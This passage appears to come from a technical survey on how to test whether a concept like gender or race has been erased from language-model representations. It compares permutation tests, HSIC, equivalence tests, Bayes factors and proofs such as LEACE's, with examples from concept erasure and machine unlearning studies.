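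A control task can still support a claim of absence, which reverses its usual role. If a probe fails to find gender but learns thousands of arbitrary word labels from the same vectors, the team can rule out a failure in the probe's training. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that a lookup table with no learned parameters is optimal for such a task, so success requires little more than recognising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the score also depends on how easily the vectors identify words. Neither result shows whether the probe could detect a faint trace of gender spread over hundreds of coordinates.

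The other baseline keeps the labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish, uses this baseline. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from those on the random copies.

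BERT's vectors may still contain information about sentiment, because even a random network gives different texts different vectors, which preserve much of what the words reveal. In another experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's word vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and still reached about 0.38 after the vectors had passed through randomised layers. An eraser that reduced gender information to the level of a random network would have removed what training added but left what words like "husband" reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about its part-of-speech results, and notes that different null models suit different questions. Only shuffled labels correspond to the null hypothesis that the vectors and the concept are independent.

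Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, compare a test that shuffles the class labels with one that shuffles each feature's values among members of the same class. The second test preserves each feature's relationship to the class but breaks the dependence between features within a class, so it shows whether a classifier relies on that dependence. After linear erasure, it could help locate remaining concept information that the label shuffle had already detected, but it cannot establish that none remains.

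### A test that needs no probe

A permutation test can use any score, and one option avoids training a probe altogether. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, asks whether examples that share a concept label have more similar vectors than examples that do not. It measures similarity with a kernel, usually the Gaussian kernel

$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

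which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. For a two-way concept such as gender, with a share $q$ of women, HSIC works out to

$$\text{HSIC} = 2q^2(1-q)^2\left(S_{ww} + S_{mm} - 2S_{wm}\right),$$

where $S_{ww}$ is the average similarity between two women's vectors, $S_{mm}$ between two men's, and $S_{wm}$ between a woman's and a man's. With the Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, this is zero only if the two groups have exactly the same distribution. HSIC can therefore, in principle, detect any kind of leftover, including kinds that no linear probe could use.

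In a finite sample the estimate is almost never zero, and shuffling shows how large it gets by chance. Each shuffle takes little compute because it changes only the grouping, not the similarities between vectors. The bandwidth $\sigma$ is hard to choose. If it is very large, all vectors look alike and the measure mostly detects differences in averages. If it is very small, each vector resembles only itself, and finding any pattern takes an enormous sample. A common compromise sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of vectors, but no single choice is sensitive to every kind of remaining concept information.

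### 0, 4 and 13 rejections out of 20

Simai and colleagues used HSIC twice, first as a penalty while training their eraser and then as the score in their tests on tweets, which were permutation tests with 500 shuffles each. Using held-out tweets avoided the false pass described above. One dataset also records whether a tweet mentions another user, and the other records its sentiment. These are the numbers of samples in which the test rejected independence from race:

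| Tweets per sample | Mention data, erased | Sentiment data, erased | Either dataset, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The bottom row shows that race is not completely gone. If the erased vectors were independent of race, the test would reject in about one sample out of 20, and the probability of ten or more rejections would be around one in 100 million.

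The results also support the claim that the eraser removed most of the dependence. Simai and colleagues report that HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on the mention data and 67 on the sentiment data, even when they compared the upper end of the interval for the erased vectors with the lower end for the unedited ones. HSIC squares the distance between the two groups, so a factor of 84 means the distance shrank by a factor of about nine.

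The top row is weaker evidence than it seems. Zero rejections in 20 samples are compatible with a test that detects the leftover up to 17% of the time, so most null results at this size would be uninformative. The unedited vectors show only that the test can detect a signal dozens of times stronger. The 20 null results are not strong evidence together either. The samples contain 20,000 tweets in total, and a single test on all of them would very probably have rejected independence, since tests on 5,000 tweets did so about half the time.

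The choice of score matters as well as the sample size. The classifier that votes among similar tweets was 57.3% accurate on the mention data. If that is its true accuracy, a binomial test on 1,000 new tweets would reject independence more than 99% of the time, whereas the HSIC test on 1,000 tweets never did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the classifier had learned from a separate training set and the HSIC test used only the 1,000 tweets. The HSIC test may also have done worse because an eraser trained to reduce HSIC removes the kinds of dependence that HSIC registers most easily, and whatever remains is likely to be harder for HSIC to detect.

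On the sentiment data, by contrast, HSIC did better than the probes. All three additional probes scored within one point of chance (63.1%), so anyone relying on accuracy would have concluded that race had been erased. HSIC still rejected independence in half of the samples of 5,000. A team that ran only one of these checks could have reached the wrong conclusion on one of the datasets.

Simai and colleagues conclude that the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect, which fairly describes their results. They measure the dependence by how much data one particular test needs to find it. Someone deciding whether to release the vectors would also want to know how accurately another person could predict race from them, and a p-value does not measure that.

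## The view that the leftover must be shown to lie below a limit

Supporters of equivalence testing want to put an upper limit on the leftover. Collecting less data makes it easier for an eraser to pass an ordinary test but harder to pass an equivalence test, which requires enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that the leftover is large.

Suppose the team had only 250 held-out biographies and its probe got exactly 125 right. An ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.5, so it would not detect a leftover. But a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would get 125 or fewer right about 6% of the time. Because this is above the usual 5% level, the team cannot rule out a leftover of five points, and an equivalence test with a five-point margin fails.

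With an equivalence test, a large sample also no longer counts against a good eraser. If the true leftover is one point, an ordinary test will detect it given enough biographies, but an equivalence test with a margin of five points becomes more likely to pass the eraser as the sample grows.

*Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) traces the method to bioequivalence studies, in which researchers try to show that two formulations of a drug produce average responses that differ too little to matter clinically. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) credits to the statistician Donald Schuirmann's papers from 1981 and 1987.

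### Two one-sided tests

Let $L$ be the leftover, meaning the probe's true accuracy minus chance, and let $m$ be the margin. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: |L| \ge m \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: |L| < m.$$

The null hypothesis covers two possibilities, $L \ge m$ and $L \le -m$, and TOST tests each one separately at the 5% level. The team can claim equivalence only if it rejects both, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

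In the earlier example, the probe answered correctly for 515 of the 1,000 biographies. With a margin of five points, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would get 515 or fewer right about 1.4% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 45% would get 515 or more right about 0.002% of the time. The larger p-value is 0.014, so the data support the claim that the leftover is below five points. With a margin of three points, the upper limit is a true accuracy of 53% and the p-value is about 0.18, so the data do not support the claim that the leftover is below three points.

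Running two tests usually requires a stricter cut-off, because each test can produce a false positive. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains why TOST doesn't need one, using the example of a food-safety study meant to show that a new potato variety contains about as much of some molecule as an existing one. The difference between the varieties cannot be both above the upper limit and below the lower one, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the probability of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

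A confidence interval gives the same verdict. The 90% interval for the probe's accuracy is

$$0.515 \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.515 \times 0.485}{1000}} = 0.515 \pm 0.026,$$

or about 48.9% to 54.1%. The test passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This one fits between 45% and 55% but not between 47% and 53%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail, which makes 54.1% the upper 95% limit on the probe's accuracy.

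*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies both versions of the rule to test whether a small neural network probe and a linear probe perform equally well across ten models, within a margin of 0.03 on a correlation score.

A small margin is hard to meet under this rule. Avitan and colleagues used 2,400 texts in each test, which gives a 90% interval that extends about 1.7 points in each direction. Even a probe exactly at the majority rate would therefore fail an equivalence test with their half-point limit as its margin. Taken at face value, the scores they counted as "at chance" would support a limit of just over two points, but the true limit is probably higher because of how they selected those scores.

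### Scores below chance

The lower of the two tests is needed because accuracy below chance can also indicate leftover information. Suppose the probe had classified only 430 of the 1,000 biographies correctly. Anyone could reverse its answers and get 570 right. The 90% interval for the original probe runs from 40.4% to 45.6%, so the probe would easily pass the upper test. It would fail the lower test because the interval extends below 45%.

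With more than two classes, there is no single way to reverse a probe's answers, but consistent mistakes can still carry information. *Predicting Cognitive Tasks from Single-Channel EEG through Task-Semantic Alignment* (2026) tried to identify from brain waves which of ten tasks people were doing, and one of its models scored below the 10% expected from guessing in one analysis. The paper warns against dismissing low scores as random guessing, because the models' errors were systematic. It adds that relabelling the predictions after looking at the errors would create a new, exploratory decoder. Similarly, a team that reverses its probe's answers has to test the reversed probe on new biographies.

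A low score doesn't always indicate information. If 54% of the biographies are of men, a probe that guesses by tossing a coin scores about 50%, four points below the majority rate. Avitan and colleagues measure distance from the majority rate in both directions when they select an eraser, and take lower scores as a sign of "over-erasing". But when the groups are uneven in size, a probe that has learned nothing could also score below the majority rate. Balanced accuracy avoids this ambiguity because any probe that ignores the vectors has an expected score of 50%.

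Only the upper limit matters when the measure of dependence cannot fall below its no-information value, as with HSIC, whose true value is never negative. An upper limit is also enough when the question is whether one eraser leaks more than another, because leaking less is an improvement. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares a modified version of LEACE with the original and limits only how much more the modified version may leak.

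### Four combinations of results

A team can run an ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same scores, since they have different null hypotheses. The examples in this table use a margin of five points on balanced biographies:

| Ordinary test | Equivalence test | Meaning | Example, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not reject zero leftover | Passes | Any leftover is probably below the limit | 515 of 1,000 right: 48.9% to 54.1% |
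| Rejects zero leftover | Passes | A leftover exists, but it is probably below the limit | 5,200 of 10,000 right: 51.2% to 52.8% |
| Rejects zero leftover | Fails | A leftover exists and may exceed the limit | 560 of 1,000 right: 53.4% to 58.6% |
| Does not reject zero leftover | Fails | Undecided | 125 of 250 right: 44.8% to 55.2% |

Results like the second row's are common with large samples, though they look contradictory. A team with that result should report both that the eraser left some information about gender and that this probe could not use it to gain five points. In the third row, the interval starts at 53.4%, so the data show that a leftover exists but not that it is larger than five points. Showing that would require the whole interval to lie above 55%.

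All four combinations occur in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which compares an ordinary linear probe with one fitted after erasing a nuisance attribute. In one setting with Amazon reviews, the difference in how well the two probes decoded the concept was 0.003, with a 90% interval from 0.001 to 0.005. The interval excludes zero, but the paper still counts the probes as equivalent. In a milder setting, the difference and both ends of its interval rounded to zero. On a dataset of restaurant reviews, the difference was 0.009, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.023, which establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. In a fourth comparison, the interval ran from 0.030 to 0.049, which shows a clear difference.

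Researchers often treat the fourth row of the table as if it were the first. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited claims that compressing a language model had left its performance practically unchanged. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a numerical margin fixed in advance, and five came with too little information to assess numerically. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and notes that an evaluation too small to certify equivalence gives no reason to think that the models differ.

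Singh also found that averages can hide large changes in individual answers. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but about 9% of the answers changed from right to wrong between them, and almost as many changed from wrong to right. Probe scores can cancel in the same way. If a probe is 60% accurate on nurses' biographies and 40% accurate on an equal number of surgeons', its overall accuracy is 50%, and it passes an equivalence test on the average.

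Some researchers report the smallest margin their data would have passed. For the 1,000 biographies, this is 4.1 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for several null results and calls the values exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are negligible. One of its replications had 33 observations and an estimated effect of only −0.08 standard deviations, but the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. Readers can compare an exclusion bound with their own limit, but a team that chooses a margin of five points after seeing the 4.1 has not run the test described above.

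### Equivalent methods, recoverable classes

Machine unlearning provides a detailed example of equivalence testing on representations. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied SalUn, a method that makes an image classifier forget one class, such as cats, by changing only the weights that seem most relevant to that class. To test whether the selection matters, they compared it with changing an equally large random set of weights and with changing all of them, keeping the rest of the training the same.

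They used CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, and repeated the experiment for each class with three random seeds. Averaging over the seeds gave ten paired differences for each comparison. They fixed a margin of five percentage points in advance, based on how much the results varied between seeds.

Their main measure was prototype recovery. They averaged the vectors of five images from the forgotten class and checked how often other images of that class were closest to this average. These are the recovery rates:

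| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's selected weights | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random weights | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, all three comparisons between the unlearning methods passed the equivalence test, with p-values below 0.001. This is good evidence that the choice of weights makes little difference to recovery, but it does not show that the class is gone. None of the unlearned models still predicted the forgotten class, yet it could be recovered more than 90% of the time, against 41.5% in a retrained model that had never trained on it. The methods are equivalent because they all leave behind about the same large amount of information. A test of absence would have to compare each method with the retrained model, and there the gap was about 52 points.

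The researchers tested ten of the hundred finer-grained classes in CIFAR-100. The differences between methods were again small, at most 1.9 points, but they varied so much from class to class that the equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.08. Ordinary tests found no differences either. Habbati and colleagues report these comparisons as unresolved and estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to resolve them. Scores from a linear probe varied less, and on that measure the three methods were equivalent on CIFAR-100 too.

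The last comparison in that column could wrongly suggest that SalUn had removed the class. SalUn and the retrained model both had a recovery rate of 25.5%, and an ordinary test found no significant difference. But a linear probe identified 92.5% of the forgotten class's images in SalUn's vectors and 87.4% in the retrained model's, a gap of five points that prototype recovery had missed. The retrained model's result also shows that a class can be easy to identify from the vectors of a model that never trained on it, so matching a retrained model is a weaker standard than making the class unpredictable.

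The researchers then froze the final layers and changed only earlier weights. On CIFAR-100, recovery rose to 59.0%, 33.5 points above SalUn. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.00001, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of about 1. In this case the equivalence test failed and the difference is real, but the evidence for the difference is its size relative to its uncertainty, not the failed test.

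### Reading a failed test as a difference

People can also wrongly conclude that a difference is large because an equivalence test failed to show that it was small.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, studied whether unlearning can stop a model from imitating books. They trained a small Llama model on passages from old Dutch literary works, then used an unlearning method to make it forget some of them. Another language model scored from 0 to 1 how closely the outputs resembled the originals in features such as plot and narrative voice. The researchers planned to test whether the unlearned model had returned to its state before the training, with a margin of 0.1. They would interpret a failed test as remaining similarity or overcorrection, without allowing for the possibility that the data were too noisy to decide.

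The results table they cite for this shows why the missing option matters. For English world-building, the average scores differed by 0.08, which is inside the 0.1 margin, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.30. The data do not show whether the true difference is above or below 0.1. But the table marks the comparison "No" for equivalence, and its caption describes equivalence as rejected whenever the p-value exceeds 0.05.

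For exact copying in English, the difference was 0.45 and the p-value was 0.99. A one-sided test in the opposite direction would have a p-value of about 0.01, so in this case the data do support a difference larger than the margin. The table has the same "No" for both cases.

The table also compares a different pair of models from the text. Scharrenberg and Sun say that the unlearned model did not return to the original baseline. The table instead compares the unlearned model with the model before unlearning, on works that it was supposed to retain, where equivalence would have been the desired result.

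Their broader conclusion, that some similarity remains, may still be right. On the retained works, the English model's stylistic scores averaged 0.30 before any training on the books and well above 0.8 after unlearning, a gap far too large for the choice of test to explain. On the works it was supposed to forget, the scores were 0.18 before training and roughly 0.25 to 0.35 after unlearning. That gap is close to the margin, so a correctly interpreted equivalence test would be most useful there.

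### When a properly retrained model fails

*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* offers an alternative to equivalence testing for the problem that exact equality is too strict. As described earlier, its sensitive tests rejected even models retrained with a different batch size or fewer training steps. The researchers had trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget ten images. Three of their four tests of exact equality always rejected every model they compared with the retrained one.

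They also tried a test that tolerates a small difference. It still rejected the model with fewer training steps every time and the one with a different batch size 40% of the time. The test's null hypothesis is that the difference lies within the tolerance, so a team could still pass by collecting too little data. An equivalence test with the same tolerance as its margin would require evidence that the difference lies within that margin.

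Their solution is a three-sample test, which adds the original model as a reference. Let $M$ be the original model, $M_u$ the unlearned one and $M_r$ the retrained one. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: d(M_u, M_r) \le d(M_u, M),$$

where $d$ is a kernel-based distance between the models' output distributions. In words, the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original. Rejecting this is evidence that unlearning failed.

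The test never rejected the two differently retrained models or a method that trains on random labels for the forgotten images, but it rejected three other methods every time. The researchers implemented all of these methods in simplified form and do not treat the results as a ranking.

The three-sample test avoids the need to choose a margin by testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This helps it avoid false alarms about harmless changes in training, but it has two weaknesses as a test of absence. First, a model only slightly closer to the retrained version than to the original satisfies the null hypothesis, although much of the unwanted influence may remain. Second, the null hypothesis is again that unlearning worked, so a small sample makes a pass more likely. A team could fix the second problem by swapping the hypotheses, so that a pass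 requires evidence that the unlearned model is closer to the retrained one.

### Weighing the null hypothesis directly

Bayes factors offer another way to distinguish evidence of absence from a lack of evidence. A Bayes factor compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses:

$$B_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no leftover})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{some leftover})}.$$

A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of the null hypothesis means that the data are ten times as probable if there is no leftover as if there is some. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore favour the null hypothesis. *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects* (2020), a brain-decoding study, followed a common convention of treating a factor of more than 3 in either direction as evidence for the favoured hypothesis and anything in between as insufficient.

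The denominator is the difficult part. "Some leftover" does not predict any particular score until the team says how probable each size of leftover would be. This is the prior, and it can change the conclusion. For 515 correct answers out of 1,000, these are the Bayes factors under three priors, each of which treats all accuracies within its range as equally likely:

| Possible accuracy if there is a leftover | Bayes factor for no leftover |
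|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 9.7 |
| 50% to 60% | 1.9 |
| 50% to 53% | 0.7 |

With the first prior, the data count as evidence of absence. Under that prior, a typical leftover is about 25 points, and a score of 515 is very unlikely if the leftover is that large. With the other two priors, the result is inconclusive, though under the third it slightly favours a leftover. The prior therefore acts partly like a margin, because it determines which sizes of leftover the null hypothesis is compared against. A reader can easily miss this if a team reports only the 9.7.

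Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani (2014), in *Statistical independence for the evaluation of classifier-based diagnosis*, used Bayes factors to test whether classifiers' predictions of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) depend on the true diagnoses or are independent of them. They reanalysed results from their earlier study, *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*. Two classifiers, which used differently processed brain scans, were both 61% accurate, but about 62% of the people in the dataset did not have ADHD, so judging by accuracy would have put both at chance. The Bayes factor favoured dependence by about 85 to 1 for one classifier and gave no such support for the other, because their errors followed different patterns. The figure of 85 is probably somewhat too high, since the predictions came from cross-validation and the formula treats them as independent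 of one another.

Their simulated examples show how slowly evidence for absence accumulates. In a test on 90 healthy people and 10 patients, perfect predictions favoured dependence by more than 300 million to 1, while predictions that matched random guessing exactly favoured independence by only about 2.6 to 1, below the usual threshold of 3.

Olivetti and colleagues call the exact form of the prior "a matter of debate". They calculate the Bayes factor for dependence under many priors and report the smallest. This is cautious when researchers hope to show that a classifier works, but incautious when they hope to show that information is absent, because the smallest factor for dependence is the largest for independence. Researchers who hope to show absence should report the Bayes factor under the prior least favourable to their claim.

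Bayes factors and equivalence tests of this kind both evaluate the predictions of a single probe. On the erased tweets, a neural network scored less than three points above chance, and the classifier that votes among similar tweets scored about seven points above chance. If those are their true accuracies, then with enough test data the neural network would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin and the other classifier would fail it, even though both use the same vectors.

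## The view that only a proof can establish absence

An equivalence test bounds how much concept information one probe can recover after erasure, but another probe might recover more. Supporters of the fourth standard therefore want a statement about every probe of some kind, which a mathematical proof can provide. A proof about linear predictors covers all of them, including those nobody has trained, and a failed training run or a lucky sample can't affect it.

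Knowing the exact condition for success also makes erasure less destructive. Belrose and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to remove 18 part-of-speech categories, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat the majority rate. LEACE removed 17 dimensions in one step. The same analysis showed that three earlier erasers also meet the condition with suitable settings, although their designers had not proved it.

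### Equal averages

Let $x$ be a representation and let $y$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A linear predictor gives each biography the score $b + w \cdot x$, and a loss measures how bad that score is for the true label. A loss is convex if averaging several scores never makes it worse than the average of their separate losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. Belrose and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent:

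1. Women and men have the same average representation.
2. Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.
3. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.

The third condition is their definition of linear guardedness. The first two are equivalent because, with a share $q$ of women and group averages $\mu_w$ and $\mu_m$,

$$\text{Cov}(x, y) = q(1-q)(\mu_w - \mu_m).$$

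Equal averages protect against any linear predictor. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on women is at least the loss of its average score for women, $b + w \cdot \mu_w$. The same holds for men. If both groups have the average $\mu$, both average scores equal $b + w \cdot \mu$, so giving everyone that score does at least as well as using the predictor.

For the other direction, we start logistic regression at the best constant predictor, with $w = 0$. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to $w$ at that point is $-\text{Cov}(x, y)$. If the averages differ, a small step in the direction of the covariance lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

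The paper has a two-dimensional example that is easy to restate in terms of biographies. The first number, $x_1$, is 1 or −1 at random and has nothing to do with gender. The second is $x_1 + 1$ for women and $x_1 - 1$ for men:

| | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = -1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Men | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | (0, −1) |

Setting the second number to zero makes the averages equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which also makes the averages equal but has an average squared change of only 1. After either edit, women and men occupy the same points equally often, so no probe can recover gender.

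In other data, linear erasure leaves nonlinear information about the concept. Suppose women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so the vectors are already linearly guarded and LEACE doesn't change them. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a probe that can multiply them classifies every vector correctly. Detecting this kind of information after linear erasure requires a nonlinear probe.

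Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee does not quite extend to accuracy, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for three-quarters of women and −3 for the rest, and −1 for three-quarters of men and 3 for the rest. Both groups average zero, yet the rule "answer 'woman' if the number is positive" is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, since a constant already minimises its loss. A logistic probe may therefore score at chance after LEACE because of how it was trained, and a simple threshold might still do better.

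The theorem also does not cover stacked classifiers. Belrose and colleagues note that the probabilities from a linear classifier with several classes can leak the erased concept to a second classifier trained on them, because the combination is no longer linear.

### A result the eraser cannot fail

LEACE makes the averages exactly equal in its fitting sample, so the theorem holds there whether the sample has 50 biographies or 50,000. A logistic probe that performs at chance on the fitting data confirms that the code works, but it gives no evidence about gender information in other biographies.

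For new biographies, the guarantee is only as good as the estimate of the averages. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose the two groups are equally large and their vectors follow normal distributions with the same spread in $d$ dimensions. If a linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly before erasure, an eraser fitted to $n$ biographies slightly misjudges the direction between the averages, and part of the difference survives. The best linear classifier on new biographies then has an accuracy of roughly

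$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With BERT's 768 dimensions and 5,000 fitting biographies, this is about 65%. With 250,000 it is about 52%. An attacker would need many labelled examples to find that classifier, but the theorem does not exclude it. Belrose and colleagues used separate samples of about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit and evaluate their erasers in large language models.

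### Conditions for removing everything

Simai and colleagues have a theorem about probes of every kind, with stronger assumptions. They suppose that a fixed function $f$ produces each representation $X$ from the concept $C$ and everything else about the text, $U$:

$$X = f(U, C).$$

Different combinations of $U$ and $C$ must give different representations, and $U$ must be independent of $C$. The main theorem also treats the variables as discrete.

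Their eraser is the encoder of an autoencoder. It turns $X$ into an erased representation $Z$, and the decoder rebuilds $X$ from $Z$ and the concept label $C$. If the decoder rebuilds $X$ perfectly and $Z$ is independent of $C$ in the whole population, then $Z$ has what they call perfect nonlinear guardedness. $Z$ contains no information about the concept, and no other function of $X$ that is independent of the concept keeps more information about $X$.

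The proof is short. For any $Z$ computed from $X$ and independent of $C$,

$$I(X; Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C),$$

where $I$ is the information two variables share and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about a variable. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, and it can never be negative, so $Z$ keeps as much as possible.

The theorem's premise is independence from the concept, and its conclusion is that an eraser can achieve this without losing anything else. This helps someone who wants to keep the vectors useful. But a team asking whether gender is gone still has to establish that $Z$ and gender are independent, which is what it set out to learn. LEACE's premise is much easier to check, because that requires calculating a covariance.

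Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on finite samples may not meet the conditions of their theorem. Their own results show this gap, even without the permutation tests that found race in the erased tweets. At settings they highlight, a probe still predicted gender from erased representations with about 56% accuracy for BERT and about 63% for a Llama model, against a chance level of 53.7%.

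The independence of $U$ and $C$ is also an idealisation. For example, a person's occupation belongs to $U$ but correlates with gender. In a simulation with a four-way concept, the researchers increased the concept's dependence on one part of $U$ from none to complete. The accuracy of a neural network probe stayed near chance (25%) throughout, while the eraser removed more and more of the part of $U$ tied to the concept. This suggests that the method still erases the concept when independence fails, although the evidence again comes from a probe.

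Complete absence can be proved when someone knows how the data arise. Belrose and colleagues suggest that if a known algorithm generates the vectors, it may be possible to cut the links through which the concept affects them. Nobody has that knowledge of a language model's representations of real text. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that without it, no practical method can prevent every nonlinear probe from detecting the concept and leave the other information intact.

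### A lookup table that resembles coin tosses

Tests have a deeper limitation than the weakness of any particular probe. Without assumptions about how the concept might depend on the representation, no procedure based on a finite sample can reliably certify that the concept is absent. The argument assumes that representations are continuous, so that no two are ever identical:

1. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses that have nothing to do with the vectors. The concept is absent.
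2. Now suppose someone divides the space of vectors into $K$ equally likely cells, tosses a coin once for each cell and writes the results in a table. From then on, every vector gets the label of its cell. The vector determines the label completely, and anyone with the table can predict it with 100% accuracy.
3. Draw $n$ vectors. The probability that any two share a cell is at most $n(n-1)/2K$. If none do, every label comes from a separate coin toss, exactly as it would if the concept were absent.
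4. A procedure that sees only the sample will therefore certify absence almost as often with lookup-table labels, averaged over all possible tables, as with coin-toss labels. For at least one table, it will do so at least as often as that average.
5. If the procedure may wrongly certify absence at most 5% of the time, it can correctly certify absence only slightly more than 5% of the time. Since $K$ can be as large as one likes, even that small excess disappears.

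The cells can be simple to define. If 30 of BERT's coordinates were independent, splitting each at its median would give $2^{30}$ cells, or just over a billion. In a sample of 1,000 biographies, the probability that any two share a cell would be below one in 2,000. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because a finer table exists for every sample size.

Statisticians have proved more general forms of this result. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the principle that a test has no power against a distribution that a mixture of null distributions can match. In the argument above, the null distributions are the lookup tables, and their mixture matches the coin tosses.

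Ordinary tests of whether two numbers are independent can also miss dependence. *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* (2024) shows that this can happen even when one number completely determines the other. For any sufficiently regular test with a 5% false-positive rate, there is such a case where the test detects the dependence barely more than 5% of the time.

Evidence of presence does not face this obstacle. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a permutation test limits false positives for every distribution, whatever score it uses. A team can therefore show that gender is present without assuming anything about the form it takes, but it cannot show in the same way that gender is absent. (Independence given a third variable is harder still to test, as Sutherland (2026) shows in *Conditional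 Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*.)

### Estimating the best possible classifier

Estimating the error rate of the best possible classifier, known as the Bayes error, does not avoid the problem. The Bayes error is 50% if gender is balanced and absent, and zero if the labels come from a lookup table, but samples from the two cases are practically indistinguishable. Any estimate must therefore be off by about 25 points on average in at least one of them.

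With enough data, some classification rules reach the Bayes error for every distribution, but *Slow Rates of Convergence* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) shows that no rule does so at a rate anyone can specify in advance for all distributions. A probe may therefore be certain to find the remaining gender information eventually, but without further assumptions nobody can say whether it will need a thousand biographies or a trillion.

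Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* that estimating the Bayes error is no easier in this respect than finding a good classifier. For any estimate and any convergence rate, however slow, there is a distribution for which the estimate repeatedly misses that rate as the sample grows.

Assumptions about smoothness can restore a guarantee. In *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) assume that the expected label cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between vectors. This excludes arbitrarily fine lookup tables. They pair each example with a nearby one and compare the labels. For a two-way concept, their estimate amounts to half the share of pairs whose labels differ. If gender is balanced and absent, about half of the pairs differ and the estimate is about 0.25. A lower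 value suggests that similar vectors tend to have the same gender.

In five or more dimensions, the guaranteed error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/d}$. Halving it requires $2^{d/2}$ times as many examples, which is 32 times as many in ten dimensions and more than $10^{115}$ times as many in BERT's 768. The estimate may be much more accurate on real vectors, especially if they vary mainly in a few directions, but smoothness alone does not give a usable guarantee for vectors of this size.

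### Absent for whom

Supporters of testing reply that a lookup table nobody can learn is no threat. Suppose an attacker has a million labelled biographies, knows the boundaries of all $2^{30}$ cells and remembers every label. Fewer than 0.1% of new biographies fall into a cell the attacker has seen, and the attacker has to guess the rest. The attacker's accuracy is therefore about 50.05%, barely better than chance, even though gender is fully present in the mathematical sense.

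The reply fails if someone already has the table. Belrose and colleagues point out that a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form, unreadable without the key. A more plausible case is the later layers of a neural network, which can adapt to an unusual encoding because they train together with the layers that produce the vectors. In Jiang's odd-or-even task, the later layers still used information that a new linear probe could not find. Whether an outside attacker can learn to read a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether the model itself can use it.

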